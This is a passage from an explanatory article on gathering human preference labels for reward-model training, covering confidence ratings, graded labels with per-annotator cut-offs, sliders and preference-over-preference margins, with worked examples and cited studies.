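The bias depends on which question people are asked. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (2020), the effect of overall value reversed when people had to say which snack they disliked more. A team that doubts its confidence ratings could ask half its annotators which answer is worse and see whether their confidence ratings change.

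Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, asked people how sure they were of each snack's value and of each choice between snacks. People were more confident in a choice when they were surer of the chosen snack's value, but their certainty about the rejected snack made no clear difference. They also tended to choose the snack whose value they were surer of. Certainty alone predicted 59 percent of choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

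Researchers disagree about whether people notice that their own judgments are unstable. In Brus and colleagues' data, people chose less consistently between snacks they had rated differently on two occasions, but were no less confident in those choices. However, *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* reports two preregistered experiments that varied how much an object's value fluctuated, and people's confidence reflected that variation. People may notice fluctuations they have just experienced more easily than fluctuations in a long-standing taste.

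Finally, some people are generally more confident than others. In *Are you confident enough to act?* (2022), average confidence was 93.3 percent for easy choices and 82.6 percent for difficult ones. The more decisive participants averaged 90.8 percent and the others 85.1 percent, a gap more than half as large as the effect of difficulty. As with response times, a team should compare a person's confidence ratings only with that same person's other ratings.

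### Unsure people answer near the middle

Economists have studied a related measure, cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's doubt about which decision is best for them. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) reports experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, participants said how much a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a $1 range around that answer. They expressed some doubt about more than 80 percent of these decisions, and participants who expressed more doubt also gave more variable answers when they faced the same problem again.

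Unsure people also gave answers closer to the middle of the range, so they reacted less to changes in the odds. *Behavioral attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2026) found this weaker reaction in 93 percent of a wider set of experiments.

If annotators behave in the same way, some may choose "slightly better" because they see a small difference, and others because they suspect a large one but don't trust their judgment. Asking how confident they are would help separate the two cases, because "slightly better" is evidence of a weak preference mainly when the annotator is confident.

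Another way to measure confidence is to let people choose the probability of getting each option. Arts, Ong and Qiu found in *Measuring subjective decision confidence* that these probabilities matched people's stated confidence well. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' urns worked similarly, but their contents rarely matched how often people had chosen each lottery. Chosen probabilities may therefore be a good measure of how sure people feel but not of choice noise.

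### Fitting graded labels

Graded labels need a model of how people pick them. The ordered logistic model assumes that an annotator forms a noisy impression of u and compares it with a set of cut-offs. The chance that the impression lies above a cut-off c is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(u − c))).

With a single cut-off at zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Five labels need four cut-offs.

Suppose two annotators each label 100 pairs that are about equally close, and the first answer in each pair is more complete.

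| Label | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| First much better | 27 | 50 |
| First slightly better | 35 | 12 |
| About equal | 20 | 20 |
| Second slightly better | 13 | 6 |
| Second much better | 5 | 12 |

Both favour the first answer 62 times and the second 18 times. They differ only in how readily they say "much better". If each person's cut-offs are the same distance from zero on both sides, two of B's percentages are enough to find u and the cut-off c for "much better":

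- 50 percent of B's labels are "first much better". The log-odds are 0, which the model sets equal to 2(u − c).
- 88 percent are anything other than "second much better". The log-odds are 2.0, which the model sets equal to 2(u + c).

Adding the two equations gives u = 0.5, and subtracting them gives c = 0.5. The same calculation for A gives u = 0.49 and c = 0.98. The two annotators have practically the same preference, but B needs only half as large a difference to say "much better".

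If the team applied A's cut-offs to B's labels, it would estimate u at 0.77, about 50 percent too high. It should therefore give each annotator their own cut-off, and pull it towards the group's average when they have given few labels. With 100 labels each, the difference between A's and B's cut-offs is about 3.5 standard errors, so it would be easy to detect.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this model to train reward models, learning the cut-offs and scores together from the data. They use one set of cut-offs for all annotators, so B's habit would count as a stronger preference. They also penalize large cut-offs to stop the scores and cut-offs from growing without limit.

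### How much information a label adds

In the ordered logistic model, one label gives

(4/3) × (1 − the sum of the cubed label probabilities)

units of Fisher information about u. Two equally likely labels give 1.00, the same as a forced choice on an exact tie. No scale can give more than 1.33, however many labels it has. The table uses A's cut-offs, rounded to 0.25 and 1, and assumes a barrier of a = 1 for the response times.

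| Utility difference u | One choice | Choice and time | Five-level label | Two separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

When two options are exactly tied, a graded label gives about a quarter more information than a choice alone, while a second independent choice doubles the information. A graded label becomes more informative than two choices at about u = 0.75. Like response times, grades help most when preferences are clear, but unlike response times, they still add some information near the indifference point.

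These are best-case figures because they assume that the team knows the cut-offs and that people base the grade on the same impression as the choice. The response-time column is also optimistic because it leaves out variation in reading time.

An "about equal" button on its own adds at most 19 percent more information on an exact tie, when people press it a third of the time. If they press it more than about 62 percent of the time, a forced choice would be more informative, because even people who are reluctant to choose pick the option they prefer slightly more often. If they would only have guessed, the button loses no information. Overuse seems to depend on the task, since people often pressed such a button for similar videos in Kadokawa and colleagues' study but rarely for similar lines.

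The button is also ambiguous. In Afsharrad and colleagues' model, the middle label covers both answers that seem equal and cases where the annotator is unsure which is better. Two buttons, "about equal" and "I can't judge", would be more useful. Choosing "about equal" is evidence that u is small. The team would learn almost nothing about u from "I can't judge", but would know to ask someone who knows the subject.

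### Graded labels in training

Several large preference datasets already contain grades. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from −3 to +3, and MultiPref records whether a preference is slight or clear, along with the annotator's expertise. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to use such labels:

- **Margins.** For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to put a larger gap between two answers when the label was stronger. In one version, the required margin was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
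- **Weights.** The HelpSteer2 researchers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so stronger preferences counted for more.
- **Soft labels.** A strong preference becomes, for example, a 95 percent chance that the chosen answer is better, and the weakest a 65 percent chance.

In each case, the developer has to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues compared these methods with their own on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version of their method with symmetrical cut-offs had the best average score in seven of the 12 comparisons, and one of the three older methods had the best score in four of the other five. Learning the cut-offs therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

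The model did better at predicting the labels themselves. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level 29.7 percent of the time and was within one level 72.5 percent of the time. The best figures for models trained with the older methods, with cut-offs added afterwards, were 16.1 and 48.7 percent.

The paper also reports that its model made 35 percent fewer errors on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (282 against 433), and that the average size of an error fell by 87 percent. The second figure is harder to interpret because the penalty on large cut-offs also keeps the scores small, so errors would look smaller even if the model were no better at ranking answers.

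Shifting every label by one level hardly affected the results, because the learned cut-offs adjusted. This is reassuring if a whole team exaggerates, but less so if only a few people like annotator B do, because shared cut-offs can't fit everyone.

On MultiPref, the small gain from adding annotators' stated preference strength could be due to chance. *ResponseRank* suggests that the strength labels were noisy and too unevenly distributed. Its method learns only from comparisons whose strength labels differ, and there are few of these when most people pick the same level on a two-level scale.

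### Sliders

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tested a finer scale for comparing two robot movements. People set a slider that ran from a strong preference for one movement to a strong preference for the other, in steps of 0.1. The alternative was three buttons, including "About Equal".

In simulations of a driving task, the slider improved the estimated preferences whether the algorithm picked the most informative questions or random ones. After 20 questions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the buttons when the questions were the most informative ones. With random questions, it was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the buttons. The slider with random questions therefore did almost as well as the buttons with the most informative ones.

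Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later slider answers better than ten button answers did. But people didn't rate the movements learned from slider answers significantly higher. They also found the slider slightly harder to use and didn't consider it more expressive.

The simulations probably assumed too little noise. They used a standard deviation of 0.1 for where people place the slider, while the researchers used 0.35 for real people, based on a pilot. With that much noise, someone whose true position is 0.3 in favour of one movement would put the slider on the other side about one time in six. People also differ in how large a difference it takes for them to push the slider to the end, as with annotator B.

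### Asking which preference is stronger

A team can avoid personal cut-offs by asking annotators to compare two of their own preferences. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to B on one request and C to D on another, and says the first preference is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) turns that judgement into a training margin, so that the gap between A and B has to exceed the gap between C and D.

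If the model's current gap is g₁ for the stronger preference and g₂ for the weaker one, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(g₁ − g₂))).

With g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 0.8, the loss is 0.85, compared with 0.47 for ordinary training on the first pair. The model already ranks A above B, but training still increases g₁ because it should be larger than g₂. Training treats g₂ as fixed because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference and ranking D above C.

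The main experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's AI ratings to decide which preference was stronger. Comparing random pairs of preferences gave a length-corrected win rate of 14.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 12.4 percent for margins taken directly from the ratings and 11.7 percent for ordinary DPO. The margins of error were around 1 point.

A second version included weak preferences as often as strong ones. The model predicted 80 percent of new UltraFeedback labels correctly, compared with about 71 percent for random pairs. But its win rate was only 12.3 percent, perhaps because it fitted noise in the weak preferences and so fitted the clearer ones less well. This version would also be expensive with real annotators, because it uses only comparisons that the chosen preference wins. If a preference is stronger than only a tenth of the others, annotators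 would have to answer about 20 questions to produce two usable answers.

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the preferences directly, starting from 5,000 pairs. This raised the win rate from 7.7 percent with ordinary DPO to 11.1 percent, but required about 10,000 extra judgments. Using margins from the ratings gave a win rate of 10.4 percent, and the difference from 11.1 percent is within the margin of error. RewardBench scores were nearly the same for every method.

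They argue that such comparisons are easier for people than rating strength, but no people took part in these experiments. Someone who hasn't seen the pairs before has to read four answers and two requests. Asking about two pairs that an annotator has just judged would take much less effort. The annotator's judgments would not depend on what they mean by "much better", but they also wouldn't show whether one annotator cares more than another.

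### When to buy a second opinion

| Signal | Extra cost | Main bias | Value near the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Almost none | Reading time and personal speed | Almost none |
| Confidence rating | Seconds | Higher when both options are good, and for some people in general | Flags choices that people may reverse |
| Graded label | Seconds | Personal cut-offs, and unsure people staying near the middle | Up to about a quarter more information than a choice |
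| Same person again | A full judgment | Memory of the first answer | Doubles the information about that person |
| Another person | A full judgment | Different tastes, if the goal is one person's preference | Doubles the information about the group and can reveal disagreement |

Suppose reading and choosing take a minute and adding a grade takes three seconds. On an exact tie, where a grade is least useful, the grade adds 0.26 units of information and a second choice adds 1.00. The grade therefore adds about five times as much information per second. It makes sense to collect a grade on every pair, then decide which pairs need another judgment.

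One person's label can't show whether others would disagree, so pairs used to test a reward model need several annotators, especially if the first one called the difference slight. A second opinion is also worth getting when a confident "much better" contradicts the model's prediction. For ordinary training pairs with a slight preference, labeling a new pair is often better than relabeling the same one, because the new pair can teach the model as much about general preferences and also covers new material.

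The second opinion should come from the same annotator, a few days later, if the team wants to learn what that person prefers, and from someone else if it wants to learn what a group prefers.

A confidence question is worth adding if it predicts reversals that the grade doesn't. A team that already repeats a few hundred comparisons to measure switching can check this with almost no extra work. If "slightly better" answers reverse no more often when annotators are unsure than when they are sure, the team can drop the question and keep just the grades.
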